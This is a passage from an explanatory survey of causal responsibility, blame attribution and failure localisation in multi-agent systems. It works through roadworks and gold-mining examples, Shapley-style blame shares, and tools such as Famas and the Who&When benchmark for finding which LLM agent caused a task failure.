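|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 |
| No | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the cable layer was willing, the cause consists of the surfacer's two omissions. Otherwise the cause has three parts, of which the surfacer controls two and the cable layer one. In general, an agent that controls *m* of the *k* variables in a cause and its witness W has a degree of responsibility of *m*/*k*, and if there are several causes, the highest value counts. An auditor who is 90% sure that the cable layer was willing would assign it a degree of blame of 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.03. Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that agents were willing unless there is evidence to the contrary, which reduces the cable layer's blame to 0.

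However, the method treats an agent as unable to do its task only when the preconditions don't hold, so it doesn't distinguish a surfacer whose machine broke down from one who chose not to do the work. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes agents' capabilities into account.

The published definition also has a gap. Suppose both contractors are willing, but the surfacer arrives early and covers the road, so the cable layer can't start. The plan fails because nc is 0. But Alechina and colleagues count only the "intends" variables as under an agent's control, and both are 1. The definition therefore assigns neither contractor any responsibility, even though the surfacer ruined the plan. Treating nc as a variable that the surfacer controls would fix this.

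### Why team plans are easier to compute

Finding causes in an arbitrary model is hard because a change in one variable can help in some circumstances and hurt in others. The equations for team plans contain "and" and "or" but no "not", so they are monotone, which means that turning an omission into an action can never make a plan fail. W can therefore always be empty, so finding causes doesn't require searching for facts to hold fixed.

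This gives a quick way to find a cause of a failure. The method starts by correcting every omission, which makes the plan succeed. It then goes through the corrections one at a time and cancels each one that the plan can succeed without. The corrections that remain form a cause.

A plan is easier still to analyse if each precondition can be met in only one way, as in the roadworks. Its equations are then conjunctive, meaning they contain only "and". There is exactly one cause of the failure in terms of the agents' intentions, and finding the degree of responsibility only requires counting the unwilling omissions.

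| Question | Any model | Monotone model | Conjunctive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these events a cause? | Dᵖ-complete | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Is this event part of a cause? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Is its degree of responsibility at least 1/k? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial time |

A Dᵖ problem combines a question whose "yes" is easy to confirm with one whose "no" is easy to confirm. Σ₂ᵖ problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, because even a proposed answer is hard to check. Here, someone would have to find a set of events and rule out every smaller set.

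Alechina and colleagues prove that the NP-complete entries apply to team plans too, so alternatives in a plan make the computation harder. For conjunctive models, blame also takes only polynomial time to compute.

### Guaranteeing a failure and failing to prevent it

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) uses yes-or-no notions of responsibility instead of degrees. Each notion requires that the outcome was avoidable.

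- An agent is actively responsible if its own actions guaranteed the outcome, whatever the others did.
- It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome while the others acted as they did.
- It is contributively responsible if it belongs to some coalition whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the actions of the coalition's other members would not have been enough.

To see how these differ, suppose the roadworks plan also names a backup cable layer, and either cable layer can do the job alone. The surfacer does its part, but neither cable layer turns up.

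| | Only the cables are missing (no backup) | Both tasks are missing (no backup) | Both cable layers stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively responsible | cable layer | both contractors | nobody |
| Passively responsible | cable layer | nobody | both cable layers |
| Contributively responsible | cable layer | both contractors | both cable layers |
| Degree of responsibility | cable layer 1 | 1/2 each | 1 each |

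When neither task is done, each contractor's absence was enough to make the plan fail, but neither contractor could have prevented the failure alone. When both cable layers stay away, either could have prevented the failure alone, but neither's absence was enough to cause it. The degree of responsibility is like a graded version of passive responsibility, since it is 1 for agents that could have prevented the failure alone and lower for those that would have needed others to change too.

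Sometimes nobody is actively or passively responsible. In an example from Parker and colleagues, three men push a car off a cliff, and it takes two to move it. No man is actively responsible, because his pushing alone doesn't guarantee the fall, and none is passively responsible, because the other two would still push the car off if he stopped. Each man is contributively responsible, and Halpern's definition gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Parker and colleagues prove that whenever an avoidable outcome happens, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it.

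Agents can also use passive responsibility to plan ahead. A cable layer that stays away might be passively responsible for a failure, because the surfacer might do its job, but a cable layer that lays the cables can't be. The surfacer can reason the same way and surface the road, so the plan succeeds without any communication. Parker and colleagues prove the general result that if every agent follows a plan that could never make it passively responsible for missing the goal, the group reaches the goal whenever that is possible.

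But such plans don't always exist. At the railway fork, the train and the controller choose a track at the same moment. Whichever track the train chooses, the other may turn out to have been open, so the train can't rule out passive responsibility in advance.

### Dividing the loss among the agents

An organisation that wants to divide a loss among agents needs shares that add up to the whole loss. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares ways of doing this. It defines the loss as the team's best possible average performance minus its actual average performance. For a group of agents S, Δ_S is how much the team's performance would improve if the members of S switched to their best possible behaviour while the other agents carried on as before.

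The best-known method, the Shapley value, corrects the agents one at a time and records how much each correction improves the result. An agent's blame is its average improvement over all possible orders. With *n* agents, the formula for agent *i* is

β_i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (Δ_{S∪{i}} − Δ_S),

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't include *i*.

Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. If only the cables are missing, correcting the cable layer adds 1 in either order, so the cable layer gets all the blame. If both tasks are missing, whichever contractor is corrected second adds 1, so each gets 1/2. These values match the degrees of responsibility. But if two cable layers stay away when one would have been enough, whichever is corrected first adds 1. The Shapley value is then 1/2 for each, while the degree of responsibility is 1 for each.

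Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider:

- Marginal contribution, which is how much an agent could have improved the result alone.
- The Banzhaf index, which works like the Shapley value but gives every group S the same weight.
- Average participation, their own method, which takes each group's possible improvement, splits it equally among the group's members who make a difference, and averages over all groups.

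They tested the methods on four agents who at each step choose an upper or lower level. The team is rewarded if at least *m* agents choose the lower one, but all four always choose the upper one. With the loss scaled to 1, the formulas give these totals:

| Agents needed (*m*) | Shapley value | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
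| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

If any one of the four agents could have fixed the problem alone, marginal contribution assigns each of them the full loss, for a total of four times the loss. If fixing it required two agents, marginal contribution assigns them nothing. The agents' Shapley values always add up to exactly the loss.

A second experiment showed another drawback of the Shapley value. One agent steered through a grid with dangerous squares, and another could override it, though overriding carried a penalty. The second agent chose the best policy for its own estimate of how often the first would steer well. The Shapley value did not give the second agent the least blame when this estimate was correct, so the agent could have reduced its blame by performing worse. Marginal contribution and average participation did give it the least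 blame in that case.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can have all four of these properties:

- The total blame equals the loss.
- Agents with the same effect on the result get the same blame.
- Agents with no effect get none.
- An agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that performs at least as well, given what the others do.

The roadworks plan shows why. When both tasks are missing, the first two properties require blame of 1/2 for each contractor. When only the cables are missing, they require blame of 0 for the surfacer. But without cables, the plan fails whether or not the surfacer works, so both of its policies perform equally well. The last property therefore requires the same blame for both policies, which contradicts the values of 1/2 and 0. In this example, giving up the last property seems right, because a surfacer that did its job in vain deserves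 less blame than one that did no work. In the grid experiment, however, the same property preserves a useful incentive.

The researchers also treat uncertainty differently from Alechina and colleagues. One of their methods gives each agent the lowest blame it would receive under any behaviour consistent with the evidence. With this method, the auditor without the surfacer's records would assign 1/2 to the cable layer and 0 to the surfacer, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for expected blame. The method never overblames anyone, provided the true behaviour is among those considered, but here it leaves half of the loss unassigned. In the experiments, it assigned less blame as uncertainty grew.

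### The bodyguard and the assassin

The accounts disagree most clearly when one agent reacts to another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example in which a bodyguard can put an antidote into a victim's water or wine. An assassin will see which drink the bodyguard chooses and poison the other. The bodyguard picks the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

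Everyone agrees that the assassin's act is a cause. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's act is also a cause, because AC2ᵐ allows the investigator to hold the assassin's choice of the wine fixed, and an antidote in the wine would then have saved the victim. Parker and colleagues also hold the other agents' actions fixed, so the bodyguard is passively responsible under their definition.

Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine. Under their own definition, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it. Changes to any other actions count as contingencies, which are needed to prevent the outcome but are not part of the cause. The cause and its contingencies together must contain nothing unnecessary.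 Saving the victim by changing the bodyguard's choice would also require changing the assassin's response, whereas changing the assassin's choice alone is enough, so the bodyguard's choice is not a cause.

Their objection is convincing if we are asking whether the bodyguard could have saved the victim. When we hold the assassin's choice fixed, we are instead asking whether the antidote would have worked in the drink that turned out to be poisoned.

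They also found that an agent can manipulate the degree *m*/*k*. Suppose an assassin poisons the water early in the evening, but would have poisoned it later if it hadn't already. Preventing the death means changing both the actual act and the later one, so the assassin's degree is 1/2. Without the backup plan its degree would be 1, so an agent could halve its responsibility by planning a second attempt. Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by leaving an agent's own contingencies out of *k*. They also replace the highest value of *m*/*k* with a weighted average over all the causes.

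To measure how much these differences matter, the researchers simulated a card game between two teams of two and analysed 250 games that one team failed to win. In the six-round games, that team's two players made 12 moves in total. In at least half of those games, Halpern's definition treated two or more of these moves as parts of causes, whereas the new definition's requirement about information would make them contingencies. After correcting for both kinds of disagreement, the largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. The researchers set the criterion for a correction themselves, so the experiment shows that the choice of definition can matter a great deal, but not which definition is right.

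### What depends on the model

Even with a fixed definition of responsibility, the answer can depend on how someone writes the plan. If the plan splits surfacing into two tasks, one for the base and one for the top, and nobody does any work, the surfacer's degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the cable layer's falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The Shapley value stays at 1/2 for each because it is calculated over agents rather than tasks.

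Chance makes it even harder to establish what caused a delay. Suppose the cable layer can order from either of two suppliers, each of which delivers on half of all days. It orders from the first, and nothing comes. Whether its choice caused the delay depends on whether the other supplier would have delivered that day. It would have if exactly one supplier delivers each day, but not if strikes always stop both at once. Both models fit the same delivery rates, and if the cable layer only ever orders from one supplier at a time, nobody can tell from its records which model is right. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of model can strongly affect causal claims of this kind. For their card games, they picked a class of models that rules out one type of implausible answer, and they assumed that the players' policies and all the chance events were known.

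The equations can also leave out what people expect of each other. A neighbour who lives beside the road and owns the right equipment could have laid the cables too, and would appear in the equations exactly like the backup contractor, but few people would hold the neighbour responsible. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that causality must involve more than structural equations, and adds a theory of what normally happens. Since people don't normally lay cables for strangers, the neighbour's inaction needn't count as a cause. Alechina and colleagues avoid this case by including only agents who have agreed to do a task. Adding normality doesn't settle the bodyguard case, however. According to Triantafyllou and colleagues, if the assassin would normally avoid the antidote, nothing counts as a cause of the death under the extended definitions, not even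 the poisoning.

Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the "right" one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. A roadworks client who wants to prevent the next failure might use passive responsibility to find out who could have saved the plan on their own. The Shapley value would be better for dividing a fixed penalty.

### Causal responsibility and moral fault

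If the surfacer does its job, a cable layer who stays at home has degree of responsibility 1, whether it stayed because of a forged cancellation notice or to watch football. The equations represent only the fact that the cable layer didn't do its task, not its reasons.

Parker and colleagues partly account for what agents know. They call an agent's active responsibility "agentive" if the agent could tell that its actions would guarantee the outcome, because they would do so from every starting situation it considered possible. They regard agentive responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which they don't try to define because philosophers disagree about what it requires. Their agents always know what everyone can do, so the model can't represent a contractor who honestly misunderstood the job.

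An agent can also be at fault without having caused the failure. Suppose the surfacer discovers weeks in advance that the cable supplier has gone bankrupt, tells nobody, and surfaces the road on the agreed day. The surfacer's degree of responsibility is 0, because the model has no variable for passing on a warning. Under the theory of joint intention, it would be at fault because it knew the goal was impossible and told nobody.

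## Finding the faulty agent among gold-mining agents

The degrees of responsibility in the roadworks case come from equations written for the plan. Most teams have no such equations, and writing them gets harder with each added agent because the agents affect one another. Passos, Abreu and Rossetti (2015), in *Spectrum-Based Fault Localisation for Multi-Agent Systems*, look for a faulty agent without a model of the team. They record when each agent and the whole team perform badly, and suspect the agent whose poor performance coincides most closely with the team's.

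Spectrum-based fault localisation comes from debugging ordinary programs. A programmer runs many tests and records which lines each test executes. This record is the spectrum. A line is suspicious if failed tests execute it and successful tests don't. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Sensitivity Analysis of Spectrum-based Fault Localisation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2014), gives the example of a function for calculating angles that has a minus sign where it needs a plus. Only one of three tests executes the faulty line, and only that test fails. The faulty line gets the highest possible score, 1, while the lines that all three tests execute get 1/3.

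Passos and colleagues record whether each agent performs as expected at each step. They don't record which agents took part, because agents are active all the time and every entry would be the same.

### Five miners

In the worked example, five agents collect gold nuggets and carry them to a depot. Agent 5 has a bug that makes it miscalculate its distance from a nugget. The table shows two runs of five steps each. A 1 means that the agent (or the team, in the last row) did worse than expected.

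| | Run 1: step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Run 2: step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Team | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

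At steps 2 and 4 of the first run and steps 1 and 4 of the second, all five agents have the same entry. These steps can't help to tell the agents apart, so the method removes them. It then counts how often each agent's entry matches the team's in the remaining six steps:

| Agent | Agent and team both do badly | Only the agent does | Only the team does | Neither does | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
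| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |

The Jaccard score is the number of steps at which both do badly, divided by the number at which at least one of them does. For agent 5 it is 3/(3 + 0 + 1) = 0.75. The next-highest score is 0.40, so the designer would inspect agent 5 first. With all ten steps included, the order would be the same but the top two scores would be closer, at 0.57 and 0.38.

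### Planting faults in a team of 25

For the full experiment, Passos and colleagues used a gold-mining program from a 2007 programming contest because other researchers had already tested it. They ran teams of 25 miners for 1,000 steps from five random arrangements of miners, nuggets and depot. They ran each arrangement 75 times because agents that make their own choices may behave differently each time.

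Only one agent in a team was faulty. The researchers wrote five of the faults by hand: a miner could ignore its assigned search area, conceal where it had found gold, respond late, get stuck on one goal, or fetch the farthest nuggets. They generated the others with rules that altered an agent's code, for example by deleting a plan or changing the recipient of a message. There were four types of team, depending on whether the miners coordinated their search and whether each had its own area. Teams with both features had 41 faulty versions. The other types had fewer because, for example, a miner can't ignore its assigned area if it doesn't have one.

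Jaccard is one of 42 formulas that the researchers compared. To measure accuracy, they imagined a designer who inspects the agents in order of suspicion, and calculated the share of the other agents that the designer would not have to inspect:

Q = 1 − (agents inspected before the faulty one) / (M − 1),

where M is the number of agents. An agent with the same score as the faulty one counts as half an inspection. Q is 100% if the faulty agent comes first and 0% if it comes last, and a random order gives 50% on average.

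| Team | Ten best formulas | Next-best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination, no assigned areas | 96.25% | 73.96% | 22.08% |
| No coordination, assigned areas | 95.16% | 67.74% | 23.32% |
| Coordination, no assigned areas | 97.08% | 55.83% | 8.36% |
| Coordination, assigned areas | 96.54% | 66.23% | 27.36% |

The ten best formulas, which include Jaccard, average 96.26%, which means that in a team of 25 the designer would inspect about 0.9 healthy agents on average before reaching the faulty one. The score isn't the percentage of cases in which the faulty agent is ranked first, since a method that always ranked it second would score 95.8%. The results varied, with a standard deviation of 10 to 13 percentage points, or about three places in the ranking.

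Some of the ten formulas are closely related. Jaccard and Sørensen–Dice, for example, always rank the agents in the same order, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Passos and colleagues found that formulas perform better the more weight they give to steps at which the agent and the team both do badly. Formulas that emphasise steps at which only the agent does badly perform worse, sometimes much worse than a random order.

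The 2014 study had reached only about 80% with Jaccard. It didn't remove the uninformative steps, but it also used smaller teams and a different measure of performance, so the comparison doesn't show how much removing those steps helped.

### Expected behaviour and misled miners

Filling in the table of 1s and 0s requires knowing how well each agent should be doing. Passos and colleagues ran the team without any fault and recorded the average amount of gold each miner carried at each step. In the faulty versions, they counted a miner as behaving unexpectedly if it carried less than its fault-free average. They judged the team the same way, using the gold in the depot. They describe this as emulating error detection, which they leave to other research.

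The method therefore doesn't need a description of how the agents work, but in this experiment it did need a working version of the same team. A developer whose team got worse after an update has such a version, but someone building a new team has to set the expectations some other way.

The researchers tested how the method copes with weaker signals. For each faulty agent, they calculated how often the team was also failing when the agent behaved unexpectedly. This share ranged from 3% to 98% across the faulty versions. They varied the share by deleting steps and found that accuracy stayed high as long as it was at least 10%. Increases above 40% made little difference. This is encouraging, but deleting steps doesn't imitate a detector that wrongly reports healthy agents.

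Misled agents are a more serious difficulty. Suppose miner 5 reports nuggets in the wrong places and miner 2 goes to look for them. Miner 5 still carries its usual amount of gold, while miner 2 finds nothing and the team falls behind. If this happens at three steps and nothing else goes wrong, miner 2 gets a score of 3/3 = 1 and miner 5 gets 0. Miner 2 fits Passos and colleagues' definition of a faulty agent, which includes agents whose failure was induced by another, but a designer who inspects miner 2 will find nothing to repair.

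They give a similar example and acknowledge that their tests represent such chains poorly. The 96% figure therefore applies mainly to faults that show up in the faulty agent's own work. It also assumes one fault at a time. If two miners cause failures at different steps, each miner's fault coincides with only some of the team's failures, so both miners get lower scores.

### Famas: repeating a failed task

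A team of language-model agents that fails a task may act differently on the next attempt. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) use this variation to find the cause of a failure with Famas, a tool presented in *Who is Introducing the Failure?* In their example, a team has to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper. It searches the web with an inaccurate description at step 3 and repeats much the same search at step 21. A language model given the log attributed the failure to step 11, where an agent got a "file not found" error. But when the researchers repeated the task, the inaccurate search recurred in failed runs, while successful runs used a better one.

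Famas works as follows:

1. It runs the failed task 20 more times.
2. A language model reads each log in small pieces and extracts who acted, what the agent did and what state resulted.
3. The model groups entries that mean the same thing, so that two wordings of one search count as the same action.
4. Famas scores every action in the original failed run and names the one with the highest score, together with its agent.

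The score is a product of four factors:

score = K × α × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

- **K** measures how closely the action is associated with failure. It is the average of two shares: the share of failed runs that contain the action, and the share of runs containing the action that failed. A run counts for slightly less each time the action is repeated in it.
- **α** is a bonus for actions that occur more than once in the original failed run.
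- **β** is the share of the agent's actions, over all runs, that this action makes up.
- **γ** is the share of the runs involving the agent that contain this action.

The last two factors are there because some agents act far more often than others, and a simple count would favour the busy ones.

Suppose that 12 of the 21 runs fail, counting the original. The poor search makes up a quarter of the web agent's actions and planning makes up half of the planner's. The file agent acts only once in all the runs, and the other two agents take part in every run. The formula then gives:

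| Action in the original run | Failed runs with it (of 12) | Successful runs with it (of 9) | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search, made twice | 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 12.6 |
| Planning, done once | 12 | 9 | 0.79 | 2.4 |
| Reading a missing file, done once | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 2.2 |

The search scores highest mainly because of the bonus α, which is about 7.6 for an action that occurs twice. Without it, the search would score only 1.7, the lowest of all. The bonus can also mislead. If the planner had made its plan twice in the original run, planning would score about 18 and Famas would identify it as the faulty action. Ge and colleagues reduce the weight of repeated actions in K to guard against such routine steps, but with their settings the reduction is much smaller than the bonus.

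### Results and comparisons

Ge and colleagues tested Famas on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and step. They compared it with random choice, with six ways of prompting GPT-4o to read the log, and with five standard formulas applied to the repeated runs. Half of the prompts included the correct answer to the task. The table shows the best result in each column for each kind of prompt.

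| Method | Right agent | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.71% | 14.36% |
| GPT-4o, without the answer | 51.85% | 13.54% |
| GPT-4o, with the answer | 54.59% | 19.68% |
| Repeated runs, standard version of K only | 54.35% | 21.20% |
| Famas | 57.61% | 29.35% |

Famas identified the right agent in 106 cases and the right action in 54. The standard version of K identified them in 100 and 39, so the additional factors help mainly with actions. Part of this gain may come from tuning, because the reported Famas results use a setting that was among the best Ge and colleagues tried on the same 184 runs.

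Famas named the faulty agent correctly in only about six more cases than GPT-4o. Its lead in naming the faulty action is larger but comes from the 58 longer logs, where Famas was right 41% of the time and none of the GPT-4o prompts reached 9%. On the 126 short logs, Famas was right in 30 cases, while random choice would be expected to get 24. The best GPT-4o prompt that included the correct answer did slightly better than Famas on these logs.

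The comparison also favours Famas because GPT-4o has to identify a single step, whereas Famas identifies an action that may cover several. In the fish-bag run, Famas can be right without distinguishing step 3 from step 21. Repeated actions are more common in long logs, which may partly explain why Famas does well on them.

Prompting has improved since then. *ReCast* (2026) tested newer models that read a log step by step. GPT-5.6 Luna found the right step in about 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the set of logs, while GPT-4o found it in 13% with this kind of prompt in Ge and colleagues' comparison. Better prompts also help GPT-4o. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o first flagged suspicious steps and then read the log again with those steps in mind. It found the right step in 33% of the short logs and 28% of the long ones without repeating any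 runs. Famas seems to keep an advantage only on long logs.

Famas relies on correlation, as the gold-mining method does, so it can identify a symptom of failure as the cause. For example, a team that can't find an answer may end by guessing. If the guess occurs in every failed run and no successful one, it gets the highest possible K, even though it resulted from the team's earlier trouble. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore uses intervention instead of correlation. It regenerates a step and measures how the outcomes change.

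If every repetition fails, there are no successful runs to compare with the failures. The second share in K is then 1 for every action in the original run, so the score depends on how regularly an action recurs, and harmless routine actions also recur regularly. Tarantula, one of the standard formulas, identified the right agent in under 3% of cases, which Ge and colleagues attribute mainly to its dependence on successful runs.

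### The cost of repetition

Famas takes 105 minutes on average to analyse one failure. The average is 38 minutes for the short logs and 248 minutes for the long ones. Of those 248 minutes, 136 go into repeating the task and 103 into extracting the actions. Calculating the scores takes less than a minute.

Fewer repetitions would save much of this time but moderately reduce accuracy. With 5 repetitions instead of 20, Famas found the right agent in 99.6 cases on average, down from 106, and the right action in 46, down from 54.

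Nguyen (2026), in the bachelor's thesis *Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried a simpler version that ranks roles instead of single actions. The thesis tested it on HyperAgent, the bug-fixing team from the failure taxonomy, with 20 runs of each of five programming tasks. Counting how many messages each role sent put the right role first in only one or two tasks. Counting only messages whose meaning was close to the final code put the right role first in three. More runs didn't reliably help, and with some formulas 10 runs gave a better result than 20. Five tasks are too few to establish a trend, and a language model decided which roles were at fault, so some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels.

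Repetition also requires a system that someone can run again. Ge and colleagues had to rebuild the teams from the information in the benchmark. They also needed to know whether each new run succeeded, which for a factual question requires the correct answer. Repeating a web search 20 times is harmless, but an agent that books hotels or sends emails would need a test environment. A failure that depended on a web page that has since changed may not recur.

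## Asking language models which agent failed and when

Famas has to rerun a failed task about 20 times. It would be quicker to give a language model the log of the original run and ask which agent made the decisive error, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how well this works and introduces Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs that Ge and colleagues used to test Famas.

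The runs come from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of them, each a team of one to four agents for a single question. Each team produced one log of 5 to 10 steps. People designed the remaining system, Magentic-One, by hand, and it produced the other 58 logs, which have up to 130 steps. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of real-world tasks for AI assistants.

### The earliest decisive error

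In a run τ, one agent acts at each step. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Replacing the mistake with a correct action, while leaving all earlier steps unchanged, gives a new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if this turns failure into success:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0.

A run can contain several decisive errors, so Zhang and colleagues take the earliest one as the cause:

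responsible pair = the (i, t) with the smallest t among those with Δ(i, t) = 1.

The result depends on what the agents do after the correction. The definition lets their later actions change "to ensure correctness", which could mean that the agents make no further mistakes, or only that they take the correction into account.

For example, suppose a team has to work out what a museum visit costs for two adults and a child. The current prices are €10 per adult and €5 per child, so the right answer is €25. The checker is supposed to look up the prices and correct the answer if necessary. The last two columns show what happens if we correct only the mistake in that row.

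| Step | What happens | Later agents make no mistakes | Later agents repeat their mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Planner asks for the prices | (nothing to correct) | (nothing to correct) |
| 1 | Web agent misspells the museum's name and finds nothing | succeeds | fails |
| 2 | Web agent finds the museum but reports last year's prices, €8 and €4 | succeeds | fails |
| 3 | Calculator charges for two children and gets €24 | succeeds | fails |
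| 4 | Checker approves €24 without looking up the prices | succeeds | succeeds |

If we assume the later agents would make no mistakes, all four errors are decisive and the rule picks step 1, even though the misspelling wasted only one search. Under this assumption, any mistake is decisive if the team could still have recovered at that point. If we assume the later agents would repeat their mistakes, only the checker's error is decisive. Without a checker, this run would then have no decisive error, just as the roadworks plan has none when both contractors stay away.

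### What the labels are based on

Three experts labelled the logs, which took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. They divided the logs among themselves, and for each log one expert named the responsible agent and step, gave a reason, and noted any doubts. The experts marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed these until all three agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any discrepancies.

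Machine-learning researchers call such labels the ground truth and count a prediction as correct if it matches them. Three people agreed on the labels here after reading the logs and visiting the websites the agents had used. They did not correct any steps and run the system again, so each label is an informed judgement about what would have happened if a step had been corrected.

The experts' written guidelines also differ from the formal rule. They allow some subjectivity, and the expert is asked to name one responsible agent even if none made an obvious mistake. If several agents made mistakes, the expert should choose the one whose mistake was most serious. In the museum run, the most serious mistake is probably the web agent's use of old prices at step 2, which neither reading of the formal definition selects.

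The experts settled their doubts by discussion, so the final labels don't show how often two experts working alone would agree. If a second expert named a different step in a fifth of the logs, for example, a tool as good as that expert would score only 80%.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods:

- **Whole log at once.** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
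- **Step by step.** The model sees the log up to the first step and decides whether that step contains an error. If not, it sees one more step, and so on. It stops at the first error it finds.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

Reading the whole log helps a language model identify which agent is responsible, because it can compare all the agents and see the consequences of what they did. But to identify when the failure happened, the model has to find one step in a long text, which language models often do badly.

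Going step by step is well suited to finding when the failure happened, because the model judges only one action at a time and stops at the first error, which is the one it is meant to find. However, it judges each action before seeing the consequences, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. If it wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, it has an 81% chance of getting through 4 correct steps without a false alarm, but only an 8% chance of getting through 50.

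Binary search needs few decisions, but it can't recover from a wrong one. Searching a log of 128 steps takes seven decisions. If the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it finds the right step only 21% of the time.

The methods also differ in how much text the model reads. On the long logs, it read about 17,000 tokens (pieces of text) per log with the first method, 88,000 with the second and 35,000 with the third.

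### How often GPT-4o was right

The main experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In half of them, the model also received the correct answer to the team's question.

| Accuracy | Short logs, answer given | Short logs, no answer | Long logs, answer given | Long logs, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: random choice | 29.1% | 29.1% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Agent: whole log | 54.3% | 51.1% | 55.2% | 53.4% |
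| Agent: step by step | 35.2% | 26.0% | 34.5% | 32.8% |
| Agent: binary search | 44.1% | 30.1% | 51.7% | 36.2% |
| Step: random choice | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Step: whole log | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step: step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Step: binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

GPT-4o's best overall accuracy was 53.5% for agents, when it read the whole log, and 14.2% for steps, when it went step by step. Each figure is the average of four columns, so the 58 long logs count as much as the 126 short ones. Random choice, averaged the same way, gets 20.6% and 11.6%. GPT-4o was much better than chance at naming the agent but hardly better at naming the step. On short logs without the answer, all three methods found the right step less often than random choice would. On long logs, the best result for steps was 8.8%, or about five logs, compared with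 two or three by chance.

Models given the correct answer were more accurate in nine of the twelve comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' table, by up to 15.5 percentage points, equally accurate in one, and slightly less accurate in two. The paper nevertheless concludes that providing the answer always helped. A developer can provide it when testing a system on questions with known answers, but usually nobody has it when the system is in real use.

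Accuracy fell as the logs got longer. Zhang and colleagues sorted the Magentic-One logs into five groups by length. In the longest group, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

But many wrong predictions were close. If predictions within five steps of the label count as correct, accuracy on the long logs is 43.1% when the model reads the whole log and 33.6% when it goes step by step. A developer willing to read the surrounding steps might therefore prefer to have the model read the whole log, even when looking for a particular step.

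One test combined the methods. GPT-4o read the whole log, named an agent, and then went step by step through only that agent's actions. This raised step accuracy on the long logs from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once.

Predictions that are unreliable for a single run may still be useful over many runs. All three methods most often blamed Magentic-One's web-browsing agent, and so did the experts. A developer deciding which agent to improve first would have chosen that one from either the methods' predictions or the experts' labels.

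The first reasoning models, from the winter of 2024–25, were not much better. When they went through the long logs step by step, OpenAI's o1 found the right step in 13.8% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 6.9%.

### Training a model on altered runs

A different team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model to do this task. Human labels were too scarce for that, so they produced their own by altering runs in two ways:

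- For a failed run, a language model that knows the correct answer goes through the steps in order. It proposes a small correction to each one without giving away the solution, and the system continues from there. The first step whose correction leads to success gets the label.
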